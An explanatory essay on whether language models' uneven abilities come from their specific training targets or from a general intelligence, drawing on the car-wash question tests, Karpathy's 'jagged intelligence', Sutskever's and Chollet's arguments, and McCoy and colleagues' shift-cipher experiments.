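# Whether AI capability comes from task-specific training targets or from general intelligence

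## What the question asks and how language models are trained

Language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and then produce text, including essays, proofs and working software. Their abilities are uneven. In summer 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A few months later, The Indian Express reported that leading chatbots had failed a question about a car that most people would find very easy. Researchers disagree about the cause of this unevenness. Some think a model is good at what its training rewarded and at little else. Others think training has produced a broad, general ability with gaps that are closing. The two views imply different results when a model is given a task it wasn't trained for.

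The car question came from Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka. He told several chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. They told him to walk. A version with a car wash spread across social media in February 2026, after a Mastodon user called Kévin tried it on Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), all four recommended walking, even though the car has to be at the car wash to be cleaned.

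In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich tested the question more systematically for Opper, a company that sells access to models. On a single call, 42 of the 53 models chose walking. Over ten calls each, five models were always right (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4) and 33 were never right. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, but its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were never right. This ordering is strange if the question measures overall ability, since Flash Lite is a small, older model. Only 71.5% of 10,000 people shown the same two options chose driving.

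Some later models still fail. In Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, an undated poll of 35 models, 22 answered walk and 12 answered drive. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 answered walk, while GPT-5.5 answered drive. Grok 4.20 answered drive with its reasoning mode on and walk with it off. Grok 4, which had a perfect record in Wunderlich's test, answered walk in this poll. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 answered drive in another Opper poll, but Claude Fable 5 answered drive on one wording of the question and walk on another.

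The newer passes are hard to interpret because the question was famous by then. In the 35-model poll, Perplexity's Sonar Pro chose driving, and its explanation included the name "car wash test" and a description of the usual mistake. This is close to contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, although Sonar Pro may have looked the test up.

A correct answer of "drive" also doesn't show that a model took the car into account, because a model that favours driving whenever someone offers the choice would give the same answer. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore pairs each question with a near-identical one that lacks the hidden requirement, such as an errand to buy a gift card at the car wash, for which walking is fine. On 100 such pairs, ten models still chose the cautious option, such as driving, in 12% to 39% of trials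 without the requirement, against about 10% for human raters. Li and colleagues also varied the distance for seven models whose internal probabilities they could read. The preference for walking faded with distance along much the same curve whether the errand was a car wash or a coffee, and the need for the car only shifted the curve. GPT-OSS-120B usually answered correctly because its preference for walking was weak to begin with.

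Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, built 1,145 similar traps, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided 54.8% of them. Wu and colleagues kept the items that made a model fail, so this figure doesn't show how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use. Their more useful finding is that models could often supply the missing fact once the surrounding task was removed, so in those cases they had the knowledge but had not used it.

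Jaggedness is the usual name for this pattern, in which a model does very well on some tasks but fails at others that people find easier. The name comes from "jagged intelligence", a phrase that Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, coined in 2024. He wrote that "some things work extremely well (by human standards) while some things fail catastrophically", and that it is not always obvious which is which. He contrasted this with people, whose abilities tend to improve together as they grow up.

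*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) expresses the idea mathematically. Its hypothetical system has the correct answers at scattered points along a line of tasks and interpolates between them. For a task at x, between known points a and b, the expected squared error is (x − a)(b − x)/(b − a). This is 0.5 in the middle of a gap of length 2, and 2 in the middle of a gap of length 8. Doubling the density of known points halves both errors, but the second is still four times the first, so a model can improve everywhere and stay just as jagged. Gans assumes that only the nearest known points help, and the dispute is more or less about whether real models work that way.

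### The training stages

A model begins as a network of adjustable numbers called parameters. GPT-3, from 2020, had about 175 billion. Developers then train the network in stages, each with its own target.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The network reads a passage and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, where a token is a word or part of a word. The training program compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows and computes a loss, which it tries to make small:

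L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here N is the number of tokens and p is the probability the network gave to the correct one. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* offers the example "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he…". If the next word is "deserved" and the network gave it a probability of 0.2, the loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. The program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make "deserved" more likely. The loss would be 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and 0.11 at 0.9.

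The people who wrote the text set these targets word by word without knowing it, and the developer decides which text to collect and in what proportions. Code is well covered because a program is entirely text, and public repositories also hold tests, bug reports and corrections. Most steps of a mathematical proof are also written down. Text describes the behaviour of physical objects much less completely, partly because writers leave out what every reader knows, such as that a car must be at the car wash to be washed.

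A pretrained model continues text rather than answering questions, so when given an exam question, it may well produce another. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate worked answers to prompts, generally with the same loss, computed only over the answer. They choose the target much more deliberately than in pretraining, by deciding which prompts to include and which people or models write the answers, and commercial priorities influence these choices. Code and mathematics suit this stage because an expert can write a complete solution and someone else can check it before it is used for training.

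The model then learns from human preferences. Workers see several answers to the same prompt and pick the best. Developers commonly use these choices to train a second network, a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. In the standard version, the probability that a worker prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so an answer that scores one point higher has a 73% chance of being preferred. Further training pushes the language model towards answers with high scores. The training target therefore depends on both the company's instructions to the workers and the workers' own taste. Code has a smaller advantage at this stage. A worker can run a short program, but a long proof or a large change to a codebase is hard to judge in a few minutes, and workers may prefer an answer only because it sounds confident.

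Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the worker with an automatic check. The model attempts a problem many times, and training makes the attempts that pass the check more likely. For a programming problem, the check might be a set of unit tests, which are small programs that compare the code's output with the expected output. If passing earns a reward of 1 and failing earns 0, a model that passes on two of eight attempts has an average reward of 0.25. One common scheme subtracts this average from each reward, so each passing attempt counts for +0.75 and each failing one for −0.25. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, they all count for zero and the model learns nothing from them, so developers need problems of suitable difficulty as well as a reliable check.

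The developer chooses the target here by choosing which problems to include, but can only include problems whose answers are easy to check at scale. Unit tests can check code, and in mathematics, answers can be compared with known results and software can verify every step of a formal proof. Checking advice about errands requires a person to review the answer or a simulation that shows whether the car gets washed.

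### Two accounts and a middle position

On the training-target account, a model is good at what its training rewarded and little else. Models are good at code because every stage of training supplied plenty of it in a form that was easy to learn from. They fail the car question because no stage rewarded checking where the car was. "AI does not have general intelligence," François Chollet, an AI researcher and prominent critic of claims about machine intelligence, told The Indian Express. "What it has is a lot of different skills."

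On the general-ability account, broad training has produced an ability that carries over to tasks the training did not cover. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, traces the explicit version of this claim to Bubeck and colleagues' "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", which presented GPT-4 solving novel tasks in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, suggested in a 2023 interview that a network that predicts text well enough has to learn about the world and the people in it, because text is a product of the world. Yann LeCun and Jacob Browning had argued instead, in a 2022 essay, that a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence. Sutskever has since said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", as The Yale Review reports. One can evidently accept his explanation and still think the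 resulting models fall well short of people.

Wu and colleagues' finding doesn't settle much, because both sides can claim it. A defender of general ability can argue that the models had learned the missing fact and failed to use it because of how the question was posed. A defender of the training-target account can reply that narrow training would produce just this kind of ability, one that appears only when someone asks for it directly.

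The middle position is that training on enough varied targets produces generality. A model that practises ten kinds of task can learn a separate trick for each. With ten thousand kinds, separate tricks may become harder to learn than a few methods that each serve many tasks. If so, a model's strengths begin with its training targets, as in the first account, and the variety of those targets determines how well the strengths transfer to other tasks. If this position is right, more variety should give better results on tasks outside the training collection, for the same total amount of training.

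Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* drew a related distinction between skill, which is how well a system does a task, and intelligence. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its priors (what it had before learning began), its experience, and how far the tasks depart from that experience. If two chess players start with similar knowledge and reach equal strength, one after a hundred games and the other after a hundred million, the first is far more intelligent in Chollet's sense. Because enough training data can produce skill without this efficiency, he does not accept high benchmark scores as evidence of intelligence, and he created the ARC-AGI puzzle tests for the same reason.

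### An illustration of transfer

The dispute is about transfer, meaning improvement on one task caused by training on a different one. An invented example shows why some evidence is relevant to it and some barely is. In the example, effective practice on a task equals the practice on that task plus t times the practice on all other tasks, and scores rise with effective practice. A developer trains a model with 90 units of practice on code, 10 on prose and none on tracking objects.

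| Transfer | Code | Prose | Tracking objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0 | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| t = 0.5 | 95 | 55 | 50 |
| t = 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The training-target account puts t near 0 and the general-ability account puts it much higher. On the middle position, t grows with the variety of the training. (A single t for every pair of tasks is crude, of course. Code probably helps with mathematics more than it helps with following a ball behind a screen.)

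Over the full range of t, the code figure rises only from 90 to 100, a difference that ordinary noise between tests could easily hide. Impressive programming, in tests or in paid work, is therefore poor evidence for either account, whatever its commercial value. The tracking figure rises from 0 to 100, so tests of untrained tasks can distinguish the accounts, provided the tasks really are untrained. If the developer had put 50 units of practice into tracking without telling anyone, t = 0 would give a tracking figure of 50, the same as t = 0.5 with no practice. Developers rarely publish their training data in full, so it is hard to rule out undisclosed practice for most results from benchmarks and behavioural tests.

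Training experiments avoid this problem by changing the practice directly. Adding 20 units of code raises effective practice on tracking by 20t. But researchers outside the large companies mostly work with smaller models and shorter training, where t may differ.

Correlations between scores are weaker evidence of transfer than they seem. A second model with twice as much practice on everything would have 180, 20 and 0 at t = 0, so it would do better than the first model at both code and prose without any transfer. Krakauer makes a similar point about real models, which learn from overlapping text and improve on many tests from one generation to the next.

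Comparisons with animals have a different problem, because evolution gave animals the equivalent of some practice before birth and nobody knows how many units to enter for that. Training on video or robot data adds practice to the tracking column itself. Success there shows that a model can learn the skill, but it is weak evidence about t unless the test goes well beyond the recordings. Theoretical arguments can't measure t, though they can give reasons to expect it to be high or low.

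## Theoretical arguments from training pressure and from evolution

The best-known theoretical case for expecting little transfer compares language models with animals. Karpathy, in *The space of minds*, a short blog post from November 2025, listed the pressures that shaped each. Animals evolved among rivals, predators and allies in a dangerous physical world, "where failing at any task means death". A language model spends most of its training imitating human text. Developers then reward it for solving sets of problems, and they choose between versions partly by how much people use them, which favours flattering answers. Written out in steps, the argument is:

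- A learner becomes good at whatever its training or selection punished it for failing.
- Animals could die from failing at almost anything, so selection made them broadly capable.
- Failing at a task outside the text and the problem sets costs a language model nothing.
- Language models should therefore be more uneven than animals, with strengths that follow their training.

Karpathy's example is counting the letter r in "strawberry", a question that language models became known for getting wrong.

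The step about animals is too strong. Selection acts on how many offspring an animal leaves, which depends on everything it did in its life, so a weakness can persist if it rarely matters. For example, a squirrel that can't open one nut usually finds another. Survival is also a much coarser signal than pretraining, which supplies a correction at every token. Whether an animal lived to breed provides at most one bit of information, and one bit can't show which of a thousand skills needed improvement.

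Selection was also only as broad as each species' way of life. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, point out that people can't detect electric fields in water or dodge a ball while hovering in place, and that almost any human plan would fail in the deep sea. Beetles and squirrels also evolved under the threat of death, but they can't do algebra. So broad pressure can't be sufficient for generality as people usually understand it. The argument still supports a weaker claim, that selection covered everyday movement among objects and other animals, which text covers badly. We would then expect models trained on text to have weaknesses in particular areas, such as tracking objects, rather than everywhere outside their training data.

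The step about language models needs a similar correction. Pretraining text covers far more subjects than any animal's life does, and letter counting presumably occurs in it somewhere, but it has little effect on the loss. Suppose one token in ten million depends on counting letters, and learning to count would reduce the loss on that token by 2. The average loss would fall by only 0.0000002. Training therefore pushes the model towards counting far more weakly than towards grammar or common facts.

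Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, give a formal version of this argument. They split the loss into a main part and a small part, with weight ε, that rewards longer-range or more integrated behaviour. If a skill's alignment is δ with the main part and at most M with the small part, a training step of size η improves the skill by at most about η(δ + εM). When δ and ε are both 0.01 and M is 1, this limit is 0.02η. A skill whose alignment with the main part is 1 gains about η, or fifty times as much.

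Shu and Wei's theory assumes that an ability grows in proportion to the training pressure on it. Its predictions depend heavily on how far skills overlap, which the theory represents with a coefficient. A positive coefficient amounts to transfer, but the theory doesn't fix its value. Shu and Wei also prove that, with a fixed training budget and no helpful overlap, strengthening one skill leaves less for the rest. But they measure each skill's part of the budget as a share, and shares add up to one by definition. If an update improves two skills by 1 unit each, each has a share of one half. If another update improves them by 3 units and 1 unit, the second skill's share falls to a quarter even though it gained the same amount. The mathematics makes the argument more precise but gives no independent reason to think that transfer is low.

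Karpathy has since added commercial incentives to his explanation. *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026), which a language model wrote from his talk and he checked, multiplies four factors to predict where a model will be unusually strong: how easily a machine can check the answers, how much attention developers gave the task in training, how much data covers it, and its economic value. Checkable answers let a model practise. To do so, the model must also be able to start again after each attempt and make many attempts efficiently, Karpathy writes in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced.

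Chess is the summary's main example. GPT-4 played better than its predecessor, and the summary suggests this may have been because the training data contained much more chess, rather than because the model was more intelligent overall. This is plausible, but the summary gives no measurement. The formula is also easy to fit to known results, since one can nearly always find some attention or economic value behind a strength. A fair test would require rating many tasks on the four factors before seeing any scores.

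### Old skills, new skills and the genome

An older argument is based on the evolutionary age of skills. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could do well at checkers and intelligence tests but couldn't match a one-year-old at perception and movement, which is now known as Moravec's paradox. His explanation was that natural selection refined seeing and moving over roughly a billion years, whereas abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Long refinement makes a complicated skill feel effortless. How hard a task feels to people is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine, and machines should acquire reasoning more easily than walking.

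The argument from evolution helps explain why jaggedness surprises people, but it only partly fits the current pattern. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) uses a classification of mental abilities by how well AI has mastered them. Visual perception and face recognition are in the top tier, although both are ancient. Logical reasoning and planning are in the middle tier, along with motor coordination. The classification is a matter of judgement, but it suggests that the supply of data matters more than evolutionary age. Photographs are plentiful, while recordings of what a hand feels and does are scarce. For movement, evolutionary age and scarce data both predict that AI will be weak. For vision, age predicts weakness but plentiful data predicts strength, and the prediction from data looks better.

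Moravec's argument also depends on evolution having a way to pass skills on. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador discussed one in *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019). Many animals behave in complicated ways before they have had time to learn much, so a good deal of their behaviour must be innate. But the genome is far too small to contain a full wiring diagram of the brain, so it must contain compact rules for growing the brain.

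By a rough estimate, the human genome is far too small to list every connection in the brain. It has about 3 billion letters. Each letter is one of four possibilities and so holds at most two bits, which gives the genome a capacity of about 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. The brain has very roughly 100 billion neurons. If each connects to 1,000 others, and identifying one target among 100 billion takes about 37 bits, then listing every connection takes 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

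In *Animals vs Ghosts*, Karpathy (2025) makes a similar argument against researchers who want machines to learn everything from their own experience, as animals supposedly do. He writes that a newborn zebra can run and follow its mother within a few dozen minutes, which it couldn't have learned by twitching its muscles at random and waiting for rewards. He thinks much of what looks like learning in young animals is the brain maturing. Developers can't rerun evolution, but they can use what he calls "our crappy evolution", which is training a network on internet documents so that it doesn't start from nothing.

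In *AGI is still a decade away*, an interview with Karpathy, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel objected that pretraining gives a model knowledge, whereas evolution gave animals a method for acquiring it. He argued that a few gigabytes of DNA couldn't specify every synapse. Karpathy agreed that some of what the genome encodes must be learning algorithms. The blogger Zvi disagreed with Patel in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*. He thinks evolution does supply a lot of knowledge, or at least the seeds of it, in remarkably few bits. Both views are compatible with the size of the genome, since 0.75 gigabytes is far too little to specify a wiring diagram but plenty to describe how to recognise a face or a snake.

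The small size of the genome suggests another reason why animals might be general. If the same rule has to wire millions of neurons, it can't be specific to one situation, so selection would favour rules that work in many. On this view, some of the generality comes from the limit on storage, and the range of tasks an animal must do to survive matters less. A child has read almost nothing compared with a language model, but the comparison is unfair if it ignores what the child inherited through evolution.

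### Functions that leave little trace in data

Mineault and colleagues apply a version of the training-target account to the training data. They start from the claim that models reflect their data and are reliable where data and tests are plentiful. The data consist mostly of the products of human behaviour, such as text and images. Some mental functions shape these products but leave little trace in them. They argue that models will therefore lack these functions, and that the gaps will make the models' capabilities jagged. They call the functions "cognitive dark matter" and list six domains of them.

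| Domain | What people do | Weakness that Mineault and colleagues describe in models |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognition | Monitor their own work and judge what they can do | Overestimating their own abilities |
| Cognitive flexibility | Change strategy when the rules or the feedback change | Repeating a strategy that has failed |
| Lifelong learning | Keep learning, often from little experience | Needing large datasets to take in new information |
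| Abductive reasoning | Leap from observations to a new explanation | Difficulty producing truly new explanations |
| Social and common-sense reasoning | Predict what objects and other people will do | Incomplete or wrong models of the world |
| Emotional intelligence | Recognise feelings and respond to them suitably | Tone-deaf, manipulative or harmful replies |

To test some of this, they asked GPT-5.1-Thinking, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, ten times each, to write a web app for practising three chess positions with a checkmate in one move. The models wrote competent code for a board with draggable pieces, but none completed the task reliably, most often because the positions were invalid. In one example, Black was already in check with White to move. When the researchers gave Claude Code repeated feedback, it kept to its failing approach, although the chess library it had already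 imported could have checked the positions. They attribute this to poor metacognition and flexibility, but accept that newer models may do better.

Their statistical evidence uses data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time (t₅₀) and 80% of the time (t₈₀). If a model has the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, t₈₀/t₅₀ is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32. A lower ratio means that success declines more slowly as tasks get longer. The ratio was close to 0.32 for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and has stayed near 0.2 from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos. For people it is about 0.04. For tasks ten times as long as t₈₀, the fitted curves imply success rates of about 11% at constant risk, 34% for recent models and 60% for people.

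Over the same period t₅₀ rose from 4 minutes to 16 hours, a factor of 240. Mineault and colleagues conclude that models make fewer mistakes per step but haven't become much better at recovering from them. The ratio could also be low because a model finds some kinds of task easy and others nearly impossible. Its success rate would then fall quickly as it fails the impossible ones and level off, even if it never recovers from a mistake. A ratio of 0.2 might therefore partly measure jaggedness. The human figure is also rough, because it comes from only two points in one dataset, a 50% success rate at about 90 minutes and 20% at 16 hours.

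Mineault and colleagues also classified 37 benchmarks from the launch documents of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Few of these tested functions in the lowest tier of AI mastery, which contains most of the dark-matter functions. But that tier is labelled "rarely explored", so it would have few benchmarks almost by definition. A survey of 21 intensive brain-imaging datasets found that they mostly cover vision and language, which AI has largely mastered. This overlap probably exists because vision and language are easy to record, which helped both neuroscience and AI. The brain datasets themselves can't explain AI's mastery, since developers trained language models on text rather than brain scans.

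Nobody has tested the central claims that the missing data cause the jaggedness and that supplying them would remove it. Mineault and colleagues propose collecting three kinds of data: estimates of hidden mental states from models of human cognition, records of people at work (such as eye movements or spoken thoughts), and brain recordings paired with behaviour. They suggest about 500 hours as a first milestone. They cite studies in which training on brain activity improved audio and video models on some semantic and social tasks. These results are encouraging but fall well short of showing that such data would remove the jaggedness in general.

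There is also some reason to doubt that text omits these functions so completely. Diaries, novels and debugging threads all record people changing their minds. Patel remarked that models seem most intelligent when they backtrack from a mistake partway through an answer, which at least looks like metacognition. The missing-data argument also doesn't fit the car question well, because Wu and colleagues found that models often had the relevant fact but didn't use it.

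### Sutskever's two students

In November 2025, Sutskever told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that models do very well on hard evaluations but make strange mistakes in use. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may introduce a second one, and when told about the second, it may bring back the first. He suggested that reinforcement learning might make models too narrowly focused. He also suggested that researchers take inspiration from the evaluations when they design training tasks, because they want good results on release day.

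This account of what companies do is partly hearsay. Sutskever prefaced his claim that every company has teams producing new training environments with "From what I hear", and he was guessing when he said that researchers copy evaluations inadvertently. He now runs his own company, Safe Superintelligence, and he cited no documents or figures.

The explanation also holds only if models generalise poorly. If practice on tasks that resemble an evaluation transferred well, it would improve ordinary work too, and scores would match usefulness. Sutskever illustrated this with two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, learns every technique and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career, and Sutskever said models are like the first student, only more so.

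The analogy shows that an equal score after less practice is a sign of a better learner, much as in Chollet's comparison of two chess players, but it doesn't show that long practice does any harm. If t₁ and t₂ are the students' rates of transfer to other kinds of programming, the first student's practice is worth 10,000t₁ hours there and the second's is worth 100t₂. The second student comes out ahead only if t₂ is more than a hundred times t₁. The analogy therefore depends on the second student learning in a much more general way, and when Patel asked what this student had done beforehand, Sutskever said that such people have the "it" factor.

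Sutskever then asked whether evolution could explain the human advantage. For vision, hearing and movement he thought it probably could. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours, but Sutskever recalled that his own recognition of cars was probably good enough for driving when he was five. Mathematics and programming are different because they didn't exist for nearly all of human evolution. His argument from there is:

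- If evolved knowledge of particular tasks explained how well people learn, they should learn well mainly in areas that mattered to their ancestors.
- People also learn mathematics and programming reliably, and evolution can't have prepared them for either.
- People therefore probably have a better general method of learning, or, as he put it, "better machine learning, period".

Sutskever's argument clearly departs from a pure training-target account, on which the obvious way to fill a model's gaps is to reward more tasks. He implies that a person and a model could have the same practice and still end up with different abilities elsewhere, because the person learns more from it. Adding training tasks would then fill the gaps one by one without fixing their cause. In the interview, Patel raised the possibilities of training on a wider range of tasks and of finding a method that carries more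 over from each task.

The argument is suggestive, but evolution may have indirectly prepared people for mathematics and code. People learn both using language, spatial imagination and a sense of quantity, all much older than either subject. People also designed programming languages and mathematical notation, so it is unsurprising that these suit human minds. And many people never become reliable at mathematics or code, even after years of lessons.

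Sutskever's remarks on emotion also make it harder to separate evolved knowledge from a better learning method. He recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and could still speak well and solve puzzles, but took hours to choose socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever thinks emotions may work as a built-in value function, a running estimate of whether things are going well that lets a learner correct itself long before the final result. If so, people evolved part of their learning method, and this part helps with new subjects as well as old ones. This fits his conclusion about learning, but it means the human advantage depends more on evolution than the contrast with mathematics suggests.

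### Whether a narrow target can produce a general ability

Defenders of general ability usually reply with Sutskever's 2023 argument that a network has to learn about the world to predict text well. Karpathy accepts a version of this, even though his post on animals supports the other side. He told Patel that during pretraining a network picks up knowledge and, separately, develops internal procedures for solving problems by learning to continue the patterns in text.

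One experiment he recalled gives an example of such a procedure. Researchers trained a network on sequences of number pairs that lay on a line, with the last value missing. For example, the sequence (1, 3), (2, 5), (3, 7) and then 10 should be completed with 21, because the line is y = 2x + 1. The network learned to fit the line from the examples in the sequence. The researchers examined its parameters and found similarities to gradient descent, the step-by-step error correction that developers use to train networks. So training a network only to predict the next value can produce a method that works for new lines. This does not show whether the method would also handle curves, which is closer to what the two accounts disagree about.

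Limited storage is another reason to expect general procedures, as it was with the genome. Patel calculated that a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, has room for only about 0.07 bits per token. A token to which the model gives a probability of 0.2 contains about 2.3 bits of new information, roughly thirty times as much. The model can't memorise most of its text, so it has to find regularities. This counts against the idea that models only store answers, although Zvi's comment that most tokens contain little new information weakens this argument somewhat. The regularities can also be local, like a rule for closing brackets, which saves a great deal of storage but doesn't help the model with errands.

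Karpathy suspects that models rely too much on memorised knowledge, and that this makes them worse at tasks unlike anything on the internet. He would like researchers to remove much of that knowledge and keep the part that solves problems, which he calls the "cognitive core". Zvi doubts that knowledge and problem-solving can be separated so neatly, since a person who was just as clever but knew far less would be worse at most things. If Zvi is right, a model's general ability will always depend somewhat on what its training covered, which makes a single rate of transfer look even cruder.

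Evolution is the other standard example. Natural selection favored only leaving descendants, yet it produced people who prove theorems, so a narrow target can lead to abilities far outside it. A defender of the training-target account can answer that the target was narrow but the situations were varied, which is Karpathy's point about animals. But next-token prediction also has a narrow target and very varied material, so the two cases still look rather similar.

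A better answer is that evolution is the wrong comparison. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope objects to predicting the course of AI training from the history of human evolution, because animals in each generation also learn throughout their lives and collectively take many billions of learning steps. He was disputing a different claim, that AI systems will suddenly gain capabilities as humans did, but the distinction between evolution and learning within a lifetime matters here too. Evolution produced children who could learn calculus through years of schooling that explicitly targeted mathematics. The example therefore shows that a narrow target can produce a good learner, but not that a model with fixed parameters will be good at tasks it has never practised, except so far as it can learn from the examples and instructions in its prompt.

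### Whether people are general

All these arguments treat people, or at least animals, as the standard of generality, and some researchers reject this. In December 2025, LeCun said that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that human intelligence is highly specialised. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but said that the brain can in principle learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. LeCun answered that the dispute was partly about vocabulary, and that being able to compute something in principle means little if the brain is hopelessly inefficient at it. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) develops LeCun's position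 and argues that researchers should aim for systems that can learn to exceed people at important tasks, rather than for generality.

Much of the disagreement is about what "general" means. LeCun is right that people can efficiently handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, but Hassabis is also right that they can learn an enormous range of tasks that evolution never selected for. Sutskever's view combines the two. He told Patel that a human being "is not an AGI", because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning instead. He would count a system as superintelligent if it could learn every job, even if it couldn't do them all at first. By that standard, a test of what a model can do without further learning misses part of what makes people general.

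Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and argue that intelligence has no single scale. They define a system as generally intelligent to the extent that it can use information to reach many different goals in many different settings. There are very many possible goals and settings and no neutral way to weight them, so two reasonable weightings could rank the same systems in opposite orders. They expect AI to be "strange intelligence", combining superhuman abilities with surprising errors in a pattern unlike that of humans.

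Their argument undermines any precise claim that a model is more or less intelligent than a person. Some comparisons still hold. A system that can do everything another can and more is more general however the tasks are weighted, and they accept that a chess program is narrow compared with a person on almost any plausible measure. The argument also doesn't affect the question of transfer, because finding out whether practice on code makes a model better at tracking objects doesn't require ranking minds.

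Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that failures on seemingly obvious tasks don't, on their own, show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence, and that excellent scores on an IQ test don't show broad ability either. A model's recommendation to walk to the car wash is therefore weak evidence against general ability. But if any failure can be dismissed as strangeness, the general-ability account predicts very little, so its defenders need to say in advance which unpractised tasks a model will manage. The training-target account is easier to test in this respect, because researchers can work out from the training objective where a model should fail, and then check.

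## Behavioural tests that predict failures from the training objective

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) ran this kind of check on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Embers of Autoregression*. They borrowed the method from biology and cognitive science, where researchers predict a system's strengths and weaknesses from the problem it developed to solve. One of their examples is Clark's nutcracker, which stores thousands of seeds each year and has to find them months later, so we would expect it to remember places well. In experiments, it does better on spatial memory than the scrub jay, a related bird that depends much less on stored seeds.

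The main problem that a language model develops to solve is predicting the next token of internet text. From this, McCoy and colleagues derived three predictions:

- A model will do better on a task that is common in internet text than on an equally complex task that is rare.
- It will do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text.
- It will sometimes do better when the input is a likely piece of text, but this will matter less than the answer.

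All three are comparisons. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models do worse on rare tasks than on common ones, not that they can't do rare tasks. They chose tasks on which they expected mistakes, because no difference would appear if a model were always right. Their scores therefore don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use.

### Common and rare versions of a task

The main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 2, "car" becomes "ect". Decoding it means counting back two places from each letter, so e gives c, c gives a, and t gives r. With a shift of 13, "car" becomes "pne". Counting back 13 places from p and n gives c and a. Counting back from e reaches a after four steps, so the count continues from z and ends at r.

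The procedure is the same for all 25 possible shifts, but people don't use them equally often. A shift of 1 is the natural choice for explaining the idea, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and online forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers. McCoy and colleagues found that these three were the most common shifts in a large sample of web text, with 13 about 60 times as common as 2.

They then told the models which shift to use, showed them an example, and asked them to decode 100 ordinary sentences from a news site. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It scored at least 50% on each of the three common shifts and below 3% on every other one. GPT-3.5 scored 21% with a shift of 13 and zero with the others. Contrary to this pattern, GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with 13, although 13 was by far the most common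 in the sample. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may have contained a different mix of documents from the sample.

The difference between these scores isn't just a result of strict scoring, which counts a whole sentence as wrong if one letter is wrong. Such scoring can exaggerate small differences. With 60-letter sentences, a model that gets each letter right 99.7% of the time will decode about 84% of sentences perfectly, while one that gets each letter right 94% of the time will decode only about 2%. But GPT-4's answers differed by far more than this. With a shift of 13, turning its answer into the correct one took 3.4 single-letter changes on average. With a shift of 10 it took 68.4, so those answers had very little to do with the message.

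GPT-4 showed the same pattern on other tasks:

| Task | Common version | GPT-4 | Rare version | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make an acronym | From first letters | 76% | From second letters | 3% |
| Apply a formula | Multiply by 9/5, add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5, add 31 | 0% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
| Disguise a sentence | Pig Latin, with the ending "-ay" | 39% | An invented version, with "-uv" | 13% |

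The common formula appears so often in text because it converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. McCoy and colleagues also included a control. Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but it mentions ascending and descending order for numbers at similar rates. If reversed orders were simply harder for GPT-4, it should have done worse at sorting numbers in descending order, but its scores were similar, at 82% for ascending and 80% for descending.

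These models therefore transferred very little of what they had learned between tasks that a person would see as almost identical. For example, what GPT-4 had learned about shifts of 1 and 3 barely helped it with a shift of 2.

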